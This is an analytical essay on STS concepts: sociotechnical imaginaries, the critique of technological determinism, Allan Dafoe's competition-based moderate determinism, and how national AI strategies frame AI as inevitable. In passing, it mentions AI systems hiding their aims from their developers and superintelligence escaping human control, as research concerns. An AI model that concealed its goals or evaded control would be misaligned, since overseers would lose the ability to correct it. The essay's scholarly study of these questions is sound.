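# Human control in imagined AI futures and the critique of technological determinism

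## What sociotechnical imaginaries and technological determinism are

The field of science and technology studies (STS) examines how science, technology and society shape one another. Two of its concepts are closely relevant to public debate about artificial intelligence (AI). A *sociotechnical imaginary* is a shared vision of a good future that people expect science and technology to bring about, and that their institutions have already begun to act on. *Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt to it.

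Sociotechnical imaginaries and technological determinism both appear constantly in writing about AI, usually without being named. A minister who announces that her country must lead in AI to stay prosperous is performing an imaginary, or trying to start one. An executive who says that human-level AI will arrive regardless of what anyone decides is making a determinist claim. Most STS scholars think determinism explains history poorly, but they still study it because so many people outside the field believe it and act on it.

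### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim (2009) introduced the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries in *Containing the Atom*. They thought that researchers in science and technology studies (STS) had neglected the role of governments and other non-scientific institutions in promoting science and technology, and so had said too little about political power. Their first definition, quoted in *Negotiating the future of AI*, Richter's (2026) thesis on Germany, the US and China, covered only nations. It described imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" reflected in how a nation designs and carries out its scientific and technological projects.

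In *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), which she edited with Kim, Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Under her definition, these visions draw on shared ideas of how people should live together, and this way of life both depends on advances in science and technology and encourages more of them. In *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 papers that use the concept, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025) point out that the new wording let scholars apply it to corporations, social movements and professional societies as well as states. The earlier definition excluded the imaginaries of AI companies and protest campaigns.

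Sociotechnical imaginaries are "collectively held." *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, says that one person's vision does not qualify until others share it and people start working to make it real. The British Society for Literature and Science's 2017 review of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* describes an example from William Kelleher Storey's chapter. The mining magnate Cecil Rhodes had a personal vision that rested on mining, agriculture and the physical separation of people by race, and it grew into a collective imaginary that gave the racist state of the twentieth century its infrastructure. STS scholars use Stephen Hilgartner's term *vanguard vision* for the stage in between, when a small elite promotes a picture of the future that the wider public does not yet share.

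A vision is "institutionally stabilised" when it is built into budgets, laws, agencies and buildings, so that it no longer depends on the enthusiasm of the people who started it. The original examples were all acts of state: choosing development priorities, allocating funds and paying for infrastructure. A vision can be stabilised without broad public support. Hendriks and colleagues discuss a study by Christiansen and Carton of technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air in Sweden. Technical experts and some policymakers backed the technologies, but the idea had little resonance in the wider society.

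"Publicly performed" means that people act out the vision in public, through speeches, exhibitions, court rulings or product launches. Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society gives John F. Kennedy's Moon speech as an example. Kennedy set an engineering goal and also told Americans what kind of nation they were and where they stood in the world.

An imaginary can include frightening pictures of the future, as many shared pictures of AI are, even though the definition uses the word "desirable". Jasanoff explained in 2015 that people who set out to build a new future usually start from a hope of progress, and that such hopes come with matching fears, either of what the technology may do or of what may happen to those who fail to develop it.

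Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, in *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, distinguishes a sociotechnical imaginary from a policy agenda, which is more explicit and more tied to a particular goal, and from a master narrative, which relies more on historical memory. These distinctions are unclear in practice, and Richter complains that researchers differ considerably in how they identify an imaginary in their material. It helps to look for evidence of each part of the definition separately. A national strategy document is good evidence that officials have performed a vision, and its budget lines are evidence of some stabilisation, but neither is evidence that citizens share the vision.

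### Nuclear power in the United States and South Korea

Jasanoff and Kim developed the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries by comparing the US and South Korea, which both linked nuclear power to nationhood but in very different ways. In the US, the state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology. The governing idea was "containment", meaning that competent authorities would keep the dangers of reactors under control. In South Korea, the governing idea was "atoms for development". Reactors were a means of building up a poor country, and the state made that ambition part of its scientific and political practice. In 1972, President Park Chung Hee's authoritarian constitution gained an article that called for developing science and technology to serve the national economy.

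American and South Korean laws on nuclear accidents reflect this contrast. By the early 2000s, American law required operators to insure each nuclear site for 300 million dollars, as part of total coverage of about 10 billion. South Korea capped liability at 3 billion won in 1975 (about 6.2 million dollars at the time) and had raised the cap to only 50 billion won by 2001. A poorer country would presumably have set a lower figure anyway, but the gap is very wide and is consistent with a state that saw reactors mainly as a path to growth.

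It also appears among opponents of nuclear power. When an international project arranged to supply North Korea with reactors of South Korean design, many South Korean activists who opposed nuclear power, or sympathised with those who did, welcomed the plan because they hoped it would ease tension with the North and relieve hardship there. Jasanoff and Kim argue that the two imaginaries underlay the countries' very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and to the anti-nuclear movement.

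South Korea bought its first reactors from an American company, so the physics and much of the engineering were the same in both countries. The comparison is therefore evidence against the theory that technology alone dictates what society does with it. It is weaker evidence that the *imaginaries* made the difference, because the two countries also differed in wealth, domestic fuel supplies and political regime, and South Korea was under authoritarian rule for much of the period. Someone could accept every fact in the study and still argue that each country's interests mostly shaped its vision.

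### Technological determinism and Winner's account of lost control

Technological determinism consists of two claims. The first is that technology follows its own logic, so that each invention makes the next possible and the sequence is much the same regardless of who holds office or owns the factories. The second is that technology determines social change. *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism* (Hess, 2015) quotes definitions that stress one claim or the other. Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx describe the belief that an invention, once in society, takes on "a life of its own". Langdon Winner describes the belief that "changes in technology are the single most important basis of change in society".

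A person can hold either claim without the other. For example, a historian may think that the car remade cities but that governments and car makers chose the car over the tram. Versions of determinism range from "hard" ones, which leave no room for human choice, to "soft" ones, which leave some. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has defended a moderate version.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, the most famous writer on technology as a power in its own right, declared that "Technique has become autonomous" (quoted in Aberystwyth University's guide to technological determinism). In the 1970s, the American political theorist Winner asked how this could be true when machines have no will. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) traces his interest to Berkeley in December 1964, where he heard a student urge the crowd to put their bodies on the gears of a machine they could no longer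 stand to serve.

Winner's answer is that people lose control through inattention. UMSL's lecture notes, *Technological Determinism*, summarise his argument that people may well control each separate development, but nobody controls innovation as a whole. Unplanned consequences accumulate, and people adapt to them instead of directing the technology. Winner calls this *technological drift*. A related process, *reverse adaptation*, occurs when people adjust their goals to fit the means they already have. For instance, a school that buys machines to mark its tests may end up teaching whatever the machines can mark.

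Language makes the drift harder to notice. Winner compares the definitions of "technology" in two editions of Webster's dictionary. In 1909 it meant the study of the industrial arts. By 1961 it meant all the means by which a people supplies itself with material goods, and Winner thought even this was narrower than everyday use. Using one word for everything from tools to organisations makes it easier for people to speak of a single thing that acts on them. "AI" is a similar word. Richter notes that people use it vaguely in public debate, and for many different systems.

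Winner is a critic of determinism, although readers often take him for a determinist. He attributes people's loss of control over technology to inattention, which they can in principle correct. The last chapter of his book is about Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, and it focuses on how Victor Frankenstein makes his creature and then walks away from it. In later work Winner wrote of "technological somnambulism", a willingness to sleepwalk through changes that rearrange daily life. His remedy was to treat technology as a form of legislation. A power grid or a factory layout sets rules for how people live, much as a statute does, so he thought citizens should examine it before adopting it.

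### Social constructivism and the bicycle

In the 1980s a group of scholars challenged the claim that technology follows its own logic. They argued that social groups, interests and circumstances shape what a technology becomes, a view called *social constructivism*. Its best-known case is the study of the bicycle in Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984).

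Pinch and Bijker explain the bicycle's development by asking which groups of people had a stake in it and what each group thought was wrong with it. Popular histories instead describe steady progress from clumsy early machines toward the correct design. Pinch and Bijker start in the 1870s, when the leading machine was the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing, whose pedals turned a huge front wheel directly. Athletic young men saw very little wrong with the Ordinary, which was fast and dangerous and impressed onlookers in the park. Many women and older men objected that it pitched riders over the handlebars and that no one could mount it decently in a long skirt. Pinch and Bijker call this *interpretative flexibility*: the same object was a "macho machine" to some people and an "unsafe machine" to others. Each reading gave designers different problems to solve. The first led to still bigger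 front wheels, and the second to lower machines with a chain to the rear wheel.

The air tyre shows how such a dispute ends. John Boyd Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Sporting riders did not regard vibration as a problem, many people found the fat tyres ugly, and onlookers laughed when they first appeared at the racetrack. Then the riders who used them began to win. Racers came to see the tyre as a way to go faster and stopped resisting it. Pinch and Bijker call the end of such a dispute *closure*. By their account, the "safety" bicycle, with its low wheels, rear chain drive, diamond frame and air tyres, took nineteen years to settle, from 1879 to 1898. Several designs competed during that time, and which one won depended partly on who was riding and what they wanted, even though the winning design looks obvious in hindsight.

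The study is still compatible with part of the determinist view. Air tyres were faster on a track regardless of what any social group thought of them. Groups decided which problems mattered, but the physical properties of rubber and air limited which solutions would work.

Winner had a different complaint, which the historian G. Pascal Zachary revives in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) by quoting Winner's essay from about 25 years ago. Winner wrote that constructivist methods are good for reconstructing choices people have already made but "distinctly impotent" on present ones. He added that nearly everyone outside the universities still believed people must scramble to keep up with a technology whose course is beyond deliberation. Zachary thinks nothing fundamental has changed since.

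### What STS scholars hold against determinism

STS scholars make three objections to determinism, which they often conflate. The oldest is that determinism gets the historical details wrong. Hess criticizes both halves of the doctrine. Determinists explain history by a single cause when several interact, and they treat technology as coming from outside society when society also shapes how it develops. The bicycle study supports the second criticism, and the nuclear comparison supports both.

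Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, accepts this objection but doubts that it was ever worth so much effort, because hardly any serious scholar holds the strict doctrine that technology drives society by something like natural law. Even the historian Robert Heilbroner, who is often accused of holding it, accepted the phrase "machines make history" only with a reminder of the social and economic meaning of "history". Dotson reads Ellul and Winner as arguing that technology goes unchecked because societies exclude every value except efficiency and profit from decisions about it, a claim that case studies of bicycles do not refute.

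A second objection is that determinist talk hides who decides. If a change is just the next stage of technology, nobody made it and nobody has to answer for it. Dotson takes an example from the historian Shane Hamilton. In the mid-twentieth-century United States, powerful people used the word "agribusiness" to present large-scale industrial farming as the inevitable product of technology and consumer demand. The government was in fact working to bring it about, and the talk of inevitability later helped shift farm policy towards corporate subsidies. This objection does not depend on the first. Even if industrial farming would have come to America under any government, citizens would still have had reason to ask which companies received the subsidies and who chose them.

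Constructivists have also been accused of neglecting power. *Critical Constructivism*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, traces their rejection of power as an explanation to a wider reaction against Marxism. A study that lists the groups involved with an artefact may show little about which of them could ignore the others.

The third objection is that determinism weakens democratic choice. Dotson calls it a *governing mentality*, a tacit and often ill-considered pattern of assumptions that shapes political life. People who hold it move from "we can build this" to "we ought to build this", and conclude that the proper job of government is to help citizens adapt. Alternatives that would hurt well-placed groups seem unthinkable or impractical, so they are excluded without anyone formally rejecting them, which political scientists call *non-decision-making*. Because people believe that they cannot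 steer technology, they do not try, and the unsteered technology then confirms their belief.

Dotson finds the same effect in a newer slogan, "permissionless innovation", the idea that companies should be allowed by default to try out new technologies and that society can deal with any harm afterwards. Unlike strict determinists, its supporters admit that nobody knows where a technology will lead, but citizens still end up adapting to decisions they had no part in.

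The objection that believing in technological determinism harms democracy has the highest stakes and the weakest support. If the course of technology were beyond choice, believing so would do democracy no harm, so the argument depends on at least part of the historical objection being true. It also depends on the belief itself having some effect. Dotson supports the argument with reasoning and historical examples but doesn't measure anyone's beliefs. Hess, who is broadly sympathetic, objects that slogans like "permissionless innovation" catch on because large corporations and conservative donors paid think tanks and public relations firms to spread them. If so, the mentality is partly a product of power, and a better story about technology would do little to weaken it. Hess looks instead to social movements and to coalitions with small business, labour and the technology sector.

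### Beliefs that matter even if they are false

Sally Wyatt argued in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008) that her colleagues could no longer dismiss determinism as crude or as false consciousness. In a passage that Dotson quotes, she wrote that it survives in public debate, where it helps to make technology "opaque and beyond political intervention and control". One variety she identifies is *justificatory* determinism, which people use to defend a decision. For example, a manager uses it when telling staff that automation leaves the firm no choice, whether or not the manager believes this.

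Wyatt's later chapter *Technological Determinism* suggests that the doctrine persists partly because it is simple and fits everyday experience. People buy and use devices such as phones with very little idea of where they came from or how they work, so for most users the devices do arrive from outside. Dotson concludes from this that scholars should not expect case studies to dispel the public's belief in determinism.

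False beliefs about where technology is heading can have very large effects. Zachary discusses the letter of August 1939, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein, which warned President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb was conceivable and hinted at German interest in uranium. The warning helped start the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build the weapon before Germany did, but Germany never mounted a sustained effort. The letter was not determinist in the strict sense, and in 1939 the precaution was hard to fault. Still, the expectation that Germany would build the bomb contributed far more to its creation than Germany's actual progress did.

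### Control over development and control over systems

"Out of control" can mean two things, and people arguing about AI often shift from one to the other. *Control over development* is people's ability to choose whether any AI is built, which AI is built, when and by whom. *Control over systems* is their ability to direct, correct or stop an existing AI system.

In a hypothetical country, hospitals are about to install an AI system that assigns beds. The health minister says there is no choice, because every comparable country is installing one, but that any nurse can overrule the system at any time and each hospital can switch it off. She is denying control over development while affirming control over systems. A neighboring country's parliament debates the same purchase for a year, then votes for a faster version that no one will be able to correct once it is running. The people of that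 country used their control over development to give up control over the system.

A text can therefore affirm one kind of control and deny the other without contradicting itself, so a reader has to check for each. The American idea of nuclear containment was mainly a promise about systems, that the authorities would keep the reactors safe. It left open whether the country should have reactors. The STS case against determinism is almost entirely about development. It gives good reason to doubt that a technology had to come, or had to take the form it did, but no assurance that people can control it afterwards. The Ordinary bicycle, for example, was dangerous to ride downhill even though it might never have caught on.

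A warning such as "AI will escape human control" is an *inevitability claim* if the writer means that this will happen whatever people choose. It is a *conditional warning* if the writer means that this will happen unless governments stop a certain kind of research. The conditional warning assumes that people have control over development.

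## Allan Dafoe's defence of a moderate determinism

The main attempt to rehabilitate determinism from inside STS came from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later became a director at the AI company Google DeepMind. As a student he wanted to explain patterns that span centuries, such as the rise in the speed of transport and the height of buildings. He began a doctorate at Cornell University, where Trevor Pinch, co-author of the bicycle study, taught. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Dafoe recalled the department telling him that his question was technological determinism, a straw man that no serious scholar defended.

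In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe checked how his colleagues used the term by searching for it in three leading STS journals on Google Scholar and reviewing the top 20 results from each. He concluded that scholars mostly use it as a "critic's term", a way to dismiss certain kinds of claim. The review covers only STS journals, so it provides little evidence of what economists or military historians think. But it does support his impression from Cornell that the word had become a reproach in STS, whatever the merits of the claims it was applied to.

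### A family of claims

Dafoe uses "technological determinism" for a range of positions on a continuum that starts from constructivism. A claim is more determinist the more independence and power to shape society it attributes to technology. A scholar can therefore be fairly determinist about railways and fairly constructivist about bicycles.

Dafoe thinks the easiest claim to accept is *technological politics*, the idea that people pursue political goals through the things they build. The long, straight boulevards of Paris, for example, helped the state suppress revolts by making it easier for cavalry to reach rioters.

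The idea of *technological momentum* comes from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power. Hughes argued that people can shape a young system fairly easily, but that a large, mature one resists change because owners have invested in it and workers have trained for it. Dafoe's example is the American city that spread out to suit the car, where it is now very hard to create a dense, walkable centre. He still thinks scholars exaggerate how often an early choice determines which technology prevails. People sometimes say that electric cars or wind power could have prevailed much earlier with more investment, but Dafoe suspects that costs would usually have led industry back to much the same path.

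Railways illustrate *unintended consequences* that nobody could have discovered by inspecting a train. Dafoe reports historians' argument that railways gave an advantage in war to whichever country mobilised first, and that mobilisation by rail was very hard to stop once begun.

*Technological trends* are regularities that persist for decades under very different leaders. One example is Moore's law, the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which has been so steady that engineers could predict it years ahead. But chip makers also used Moore's law as a planning target and worked hard to meet it, which makes the example less clear-cut.

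Dafoe's family of claims also includes *somnambulism*, Winner's term for sleepwalking through technological change. For example, an office might give staff phones that receive email because they are convenient, and find a few years later that managers expect replies at night, although nobody proposed that.

### Choice up close, direction from a distance

Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions tend to follow their methods. Those who study a few people in a workshop over a few years usually find choices, accidents and dead ends, while those who compare whole societies over centuries usually find trends that nobody decided on. Dafoe thinks each group may be right about the scale it studies, whereas some constructivists say that macro-historians imagine technology acts on its own because they stand too far from the evidence.

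In the interview he compares the dispute to an imaginary science of waves. Some researchers explain ripples by the wind, and others by rocks that people throw into the water. Then someone who has travelled the world reports that the water level everywhere follows the position of the Moon, but cannot explain how the Moon could pull on the sea. The other researchers would be wrong to dismiss this "Moon determinism" just because it lacks a mechanism, though they could fairly ask for one.

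The spread of farming may be a historical case in which people chose freely at the small scale while the large-scale direction was fixed. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argues that farming fed more people from the same land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers for territory. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, so most people would probably not have chosen this outcome, and no one was in a position to choose it for the species. A historian of a single valley could still write a good constructivist account of why its people planted crops or refused to.

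### Military-economic adaptationism

Dafoe bases his moderate determinism on competition. The historian Lynn White had written that a new device merely opens a door and does not compel anyone to enter. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

Dafoe calls the theory *military-economic adaptationism*. When a new technology appears, many groups ignore it or use it as they please. One group uses it in a way that makes it richer or strengthens its army, and can then undersell or threaten its neighbours. The neighbours have to adopt the technology too or lose resources to the groups that have it. After enough rounds of this competition, nearly every surviving society uses the technology, including those that disliked it.

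This can happen without constant war, because people anticipate defeat. Dafoe takes the idea of *vicarious selection* from the history of aviation. Engineers test model wings in a wind tunnel as a substitute for building one aeroplane after another and watching them crash. Similarly, a government can imagine losing a war or a market and change its policies beforehand. In 1931, for example, Stalin told the Soviet Union that it was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten or go under.

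Adaptationism is a special case of a broader theory Dafoe calls *sociotechnical selectionism*. Societies try many ways of living with technology, and some spread while others disappear. If the tastes of racing cyclists determine which ones spread, the result depends on local culture and a constructivist explanation fits. A determinist explanation fits better if military and economic competition determines the result, because fewer ways of living can survive. Dafoe pictures several layers of selection, with psychology and culture at the bottom and military and economic competition above them. The natural environment is at the top, since a society that defeats all its rivals may still be unable to sustain itself.

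In 2024 Dafoe, Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel applied the argument to forms of government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could slowly erode human influence, quotes their conclusion that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". They argue that a seemingly beneficial invention could leave people worse off if it makes unequal states more competitive.

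The theory concerns control over technological development, which Dafoe treats as a separate problem from control over AI systems. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) lists the control of advanced AI as one cluster of risks and "value erosion from competition" as another. Value erosion happens when rivals give up some safety, privacy, equality or anything else that puts them at a disadvantage. It could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

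### Perry's arrival in Japan

Dafoe illustrated the theory with Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1868), a society that he thought had deliberately gone against what competition rewarded. By his account, the regime brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make firearms, until Japan had lost the technology. He overstates the loss, since Japanese smiths kept making matchlocks in smaller numbers. But Japan did fall far behind Western weaponry, and for about two centuries this did it little harm.

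In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan with steamships that could move upwind without sails. He demonstrated what his cannon could do to the shore, demanded that Japan open itself to trade, and said he would return in a year to finish the negotiations. When the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships again, he said he would bring more. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868. The new leaders sent people abroad to learn all they could about Western industry, and by 1905 Japan had defeated Russia in a war.

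Japan's rulers had made a real choice, and it lasted as long as no stronger power wanted to overturn it. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had protected them. On the Asian steppes they would have had much less freedom and felt the pressure much sooner. The new leaders also had a good deal of choice after 1868. The threat from Western navies gave Japan strong reasons to acquire steamships and modern artillery, but it did not force Japan to model its constitution largely on Prussia's.

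Dafoe acknowledges that few cases are this clear. People usually absorb outside pressure gradually, or imitate powerful societies because they admire them, and the causes are hard to separate. A case chosen for its clarity can show that the mechanism exists, but not how often it operates.

His other example, taken from Hughes, is less dramatic. Britain long kept small local power stations, which suited its ideas about local democracy, until they became too expensive and it moved to a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament had created a board to build the grid in 1926, so cost probably mattered more than any immediate military threat.

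### What people can still steer

Much of the 2025 interview is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Dafoe describes the constructivist objection that AGI is not foreordained, and that talking as if it were "deprives citizens of agency to reimagine what it could be". He answers that giving reformers "a naive model of what's possible" does not help them. In his view, the structure of competition will offset their efforts in some places, so they should work where they can have a lasting effect.

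This is good advice if Dafoe is right about which places those are. If he is wrong, reformers will leave alone something they could have changed, and nobody will learn that they could have changed it. His employer also has an interest in critics believing that its central project cannot be stopped. But Wiblin noted that Dafoe spoke in a personal capacity in this part of the interview, and Dafoe had published the theory years before he joined the company, so the job does not explain the argument.

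Dafoe does think people can influence the order in which technologies arrive, which is called *differential technological development*. His example is the seatbelt, which someone could in principle have invented before the car. But this approach is difficult, because a reformer has to find two viable paths and predict where each would lead. Identifying even one viable next step is so hard that anyone who could do it reliably could build a very good business on it.

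He therefore recommends safety work that the market would not pay for in time. Researchers worried about AGI helped develop a way to train AI models on human ratings of their answers, which later made chatbots useful. Dafoe guesses that without those researchers, companies might have found an equivalent perhaps two years later, because customers don't want a product that ignores instructions. He thinks the problem of AI systems hiding their aims from their developers may be a better target. It might appear only in much more advanced systems, so companies would have little commercial reason to solve it beforehand.

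People can also influence which AGI gets built. Dafoe describes AGI as a vast set of possible systems with very different strengths. One might be far better than any human at materials science but an amateur at cooperating, and another might be the reverse. Some safety researchers prefer the first kind, which is socially simpler, because it would be less able to outwit people. Dafoe prefers to develop cooperative skill early, so that AI can help people and states reach agreements before faster technological change disrupts their societies.

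Dafoe thinks cooperation between states is the most important thing to work on. If humanity could coordinate globally, it could limit its use of AI to what was safe, even if the technical problem of control were only partly solved. This is a large exception to any claim that the future is fixed, because coordination would weaken the competition that would otherwise determine it.

Dafoe also says that in crises much depends on the ideas and character of the few people in the room. He gives this as a reason for advising DeepMind's leaders from inside the company. Many constructivists would agree that individuals can matter this much, but the claim fits his own theory only if competition leaves some important questions open, at least for a while.

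### How strong competition has to be

Wiblin objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and that fear of invasion hardly shapes its cities or housing policy. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but he thinks the fear of falling behind a rival still influences domestic politics.

A weaker threat leaves more room for choice. In *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, Rendall (2022) argues that a state can survive under many different policies. If so, competition rules out only a few disastrous options, and politics decides among the rest. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels and have not collapsed, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably help their economies. He suspects that this freedom may be temporary, because unusual wealth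 gives people slack and technology now changes too quickly for competition to weed out bad practices. If growth or invention slowed for long enough, selection could become severe again.

Milner and Solstad provide some statistical evidence for the theory in *Technological Change and the International System*. They examined the adoption of twenty major technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two centuries. They found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states, which they take as a sign of fiercer competition. Changes in the concentration of power came before changes in adoption, as the theory would predict.

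However, Milner and Solstad measured how fast technologies spread, and a government that adopts the tractor ten years sooner may still have had the power to refuse it. They also emphasise that established industries and other domestic groups nearly always resist new technology, often with the government's help. They cite Comin and Hobijn's estimate that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in the spread of technologies. The results support a theory in which foreign competition puts strong pressure on domestic politics, and the outcome depends on the relative strength of the two.

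For AI, much depends on how large an advantage the leader would gain. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers the argument that states must race to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because the first to get it could dominate everyone else. Such dominance would require a very sudden leap in military capability and AI that undermines existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. If AI spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep up.

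*The Manhattan Trap* also argues that if the assumptions behind a race are true, the race is extremely dangerous. This matters for adaptationism, which assumes that a technology benefits whoever adopts it. If no one could control a superintelligent system, the first state to build one would gain nothing, so competition would give it no good reason to do so. It might still build the system if it misjudged the danger.

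### Whether rivals can agree

Assadi names three conditions that could each stop competition from determining the future. A world government could ban practices that give an unwelcome advantage. Several powers could coordinate closely enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could safely ignore their rivals, as Japan did for a time because the sea protected it.

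He turns this into a calculation. If competition always decides the future when all three conditions are absent, then the probability that all three are absent is the minimum probability that humanity fails to choose its future. Someone who gives each condition a 50 percent chance, given that the others have failed, gets a minimum of 12.5 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). To bring it below 1 percent, they would have to give each condition a chance of nearly 80 percent. The arithmetic is sound, but critics of determinism would reject the assumption that competition always decides the future when the three conditions are absent.

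Of the three, Dafoe puts most weight on coordination. He describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating, but neither can commit to it, so both defect. In his 2022 chapter, Dafoe says that global institutions could in principle restrain harmful competition, but that uncertainty, conflicting interests, fast-changing technology and great-power rivalry make this very hard. In the interview, he says AI might help. Rival states' AI systems might jointly build another system that each side could check for hidden bias, and both sides could then let it make certain decisions. No one has done anything like this, and Dafoe says people should not count on it.

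### What would count against the theory

A theorist can make adaptationism fit almost any outcome, by saying that competition forced a society to adopt a technology or, if the society refused it, that competition was not yet strong enough. Vicarious selection adds to the problem, because the theorist can also reinterpret nearly any motive as fear of competitors. Dafoe recognises this, and says that one could equally attribute the behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness.

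Testing the theory requires a measure of competition that does not depend on the outcome. Milner and Solstad use the concentration of power among states. Several findings would then count against Dafoe. Societies under severe competitive pressure might refuse a useful technology for generations without losing ground to rivals that had it. Rivals under similar pressure might settle on very different technologies and all do well. Adoption might be no more common where competition was stronger. Historical cases of restraint therefore matter, but only if the technology offered a real advantage and a rival could have used it.

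### Constructivist replies

Constructivists can accept that competition is powerful and still ask where it comes from. In *Anarchy is what states make of it*, Wendt argues that the absence of a world authority doesn't force states into competitive power politics. He thinks states create that kind of politics through the way they deal with each other. His constructivism is about international relations and developed separately from the STS version, but it also challenges Dafoe. If states create the competition, it cannot be the fixed external force that Dafoe's theory needs.

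Andersen supports this with the history of the "balance of power", an idea that stood for Europe's shared public interest in the eighteenth century. In the nineteenth it came to mean rivalry among self-interested nations, and people began to picture states as separate units competing in something like a market. Andersen concludes that this picture is a product of history, not a timeless feature of international politics. But his evidence concerns how people understood rivalry, and European states fought many wars in the eighteenth century too.

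Competition can also create groups that want it to continue. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes how the success of the Manhattan Project helped to produce a military-industrial complex, in which governments and businesses invested heavily in fields of military value. It cites the historian Alex Roland's argument that military technologies are not inevitable and that people can resist the forces behind them. A weapons programme that began as a response to a rival may later survive because of its contractors. Dotson cites Dafoe's article among studies of how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable, so competition may explain this belief even where it makes the technology seem more necessary than it is.

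*Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) makes the more political criticism that computing researchers commonly presuppose a future shaped by AI. Those who accept this presupposition can only try to moderate or delay the harms. Much of Dafoe's list fits that description, since safety work at the margin and the choice among kinds of AGI both take AGI as given. His emphasis on coordination does not, because states that could coordinate well enough to use AI safely could also agree not to build some of it.

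Perry's expedition gives some support to both sides. Japan in 1853 could not have removed the American guns by thinking differently about international politics. But the US faced no threat from Japan, and its government chose to send the ships, so the necessity Japan experienced was partly the result of an American decision. Leading AI developers are harder to place, because each can pressure the others and is under pressure from them.

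## National AI strategies that present AI as inevitable

In national AI strategies, governments set out what they hope to gain from AI and what they will fund, and they describe the pressure from rivals at length. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, compared the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that all four governments tell much the same story, in which AI is coming whether or not anyone chooses it, but that each describes a very different society that AI will help to build.

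### Fourteen documents from four countries

Bareis and Katzenbach studied fourteen documents. They included any document that a government in office between 2016 and 2020 had officially published as an AI strategy, provided it contained some measures for steering AI, and added one American document from 2021, after Joe Biden became president. The three Chinese documents include the Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017. The five American ones range from the record of a White House summit with industry to a Defense Department strategy. The French ones are a long expert report by the mathematician Cédric Villani, a speech by President Emmanuel Macron and a government web page. The German ones include the national AI strategy of November 2018 and a broader high-technology strategy.

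Based on a close reading of all the documents, the study groups themes that recur across countries into four "building blocks": inevitability, necessity, uncertainty and leadership. It then explains how the blocks fit together as a story. It doesn't report how often each theme appears or whether a second reader would have sorted the passages the same way. The quotations are good evidence that the themes occur in all four countries, but weaker evidence that they dominate the documents. Some of the contrast between countries may also come from the type of text, since a president's speech is meant to rouse an audience and a development plan is meant to instruct ministries.

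### From promise to necessity

Some officials present AI as a break with everything before it, as when the Chinese government wrote that AI "will profoundly change human society and life and change the world". Others present it as the next in a line of national triumphs. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, reminded the 2018 summit of American successes in oil and medicine before he turned to AI. Bareis and Katzenbach think both versions imply that people can only adapt to AI, because experience is no guide to something unprecedented and there seems little point in objecting to the latest stage of a long advance.

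The strategies also appeal to rivalry between countries. The German high-tech strategy warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow", and the Chinese plan described AI as a new focus of international competition. Officials in all four countries link AI to economic growth, and growth to the strength of society as a whole, which makes AI seem like a national need, much like energy or defence.

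After presenting AI as inevitable, officials stress that its consequences are uncertain, raising both hopes of new industries and fears of lost jobs. This uncertainty creates a role for leaders. Macron told his audience "you can count on me", and the Chinese government promised to carry out its blueprint "with a spirit of hammering nails".

Bareis and Katzenbach draw on the sociologists Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who describe how such talk turns an option into a promise, then a requirement, and finally a necessity that other people have to support. Suppose a health minister says AI could shorten hospital queues. The national strategy promises that it will, and the ministry sets a target. A few years later, a hospital manager who asks for more nurses has to explain why she isn't using AI instead.

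Some of the quotations do not fit the theme of inevitability well. Macron's passage about a revolution already under way continues "we have to choose, we have to make certain decisions". Kratsios told the summit that "we can take hold of the future and make it our own". The US Defense Department wrote that "failure to adopt AI" would lead to obsolete systems, weaker alliances and lost markets, a warning that assumes the United States could fail to adopt AI.

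These officials take for granted that AI will transform the world, but they see their own country's place in that world as undecided. If military and economic competition is as strong as Dafoe believes, they may be describing their situation accurately. Readers cannot tell from the documents alone whether the necessity is real or rhetorical, because a government would write much the same thing in either case.

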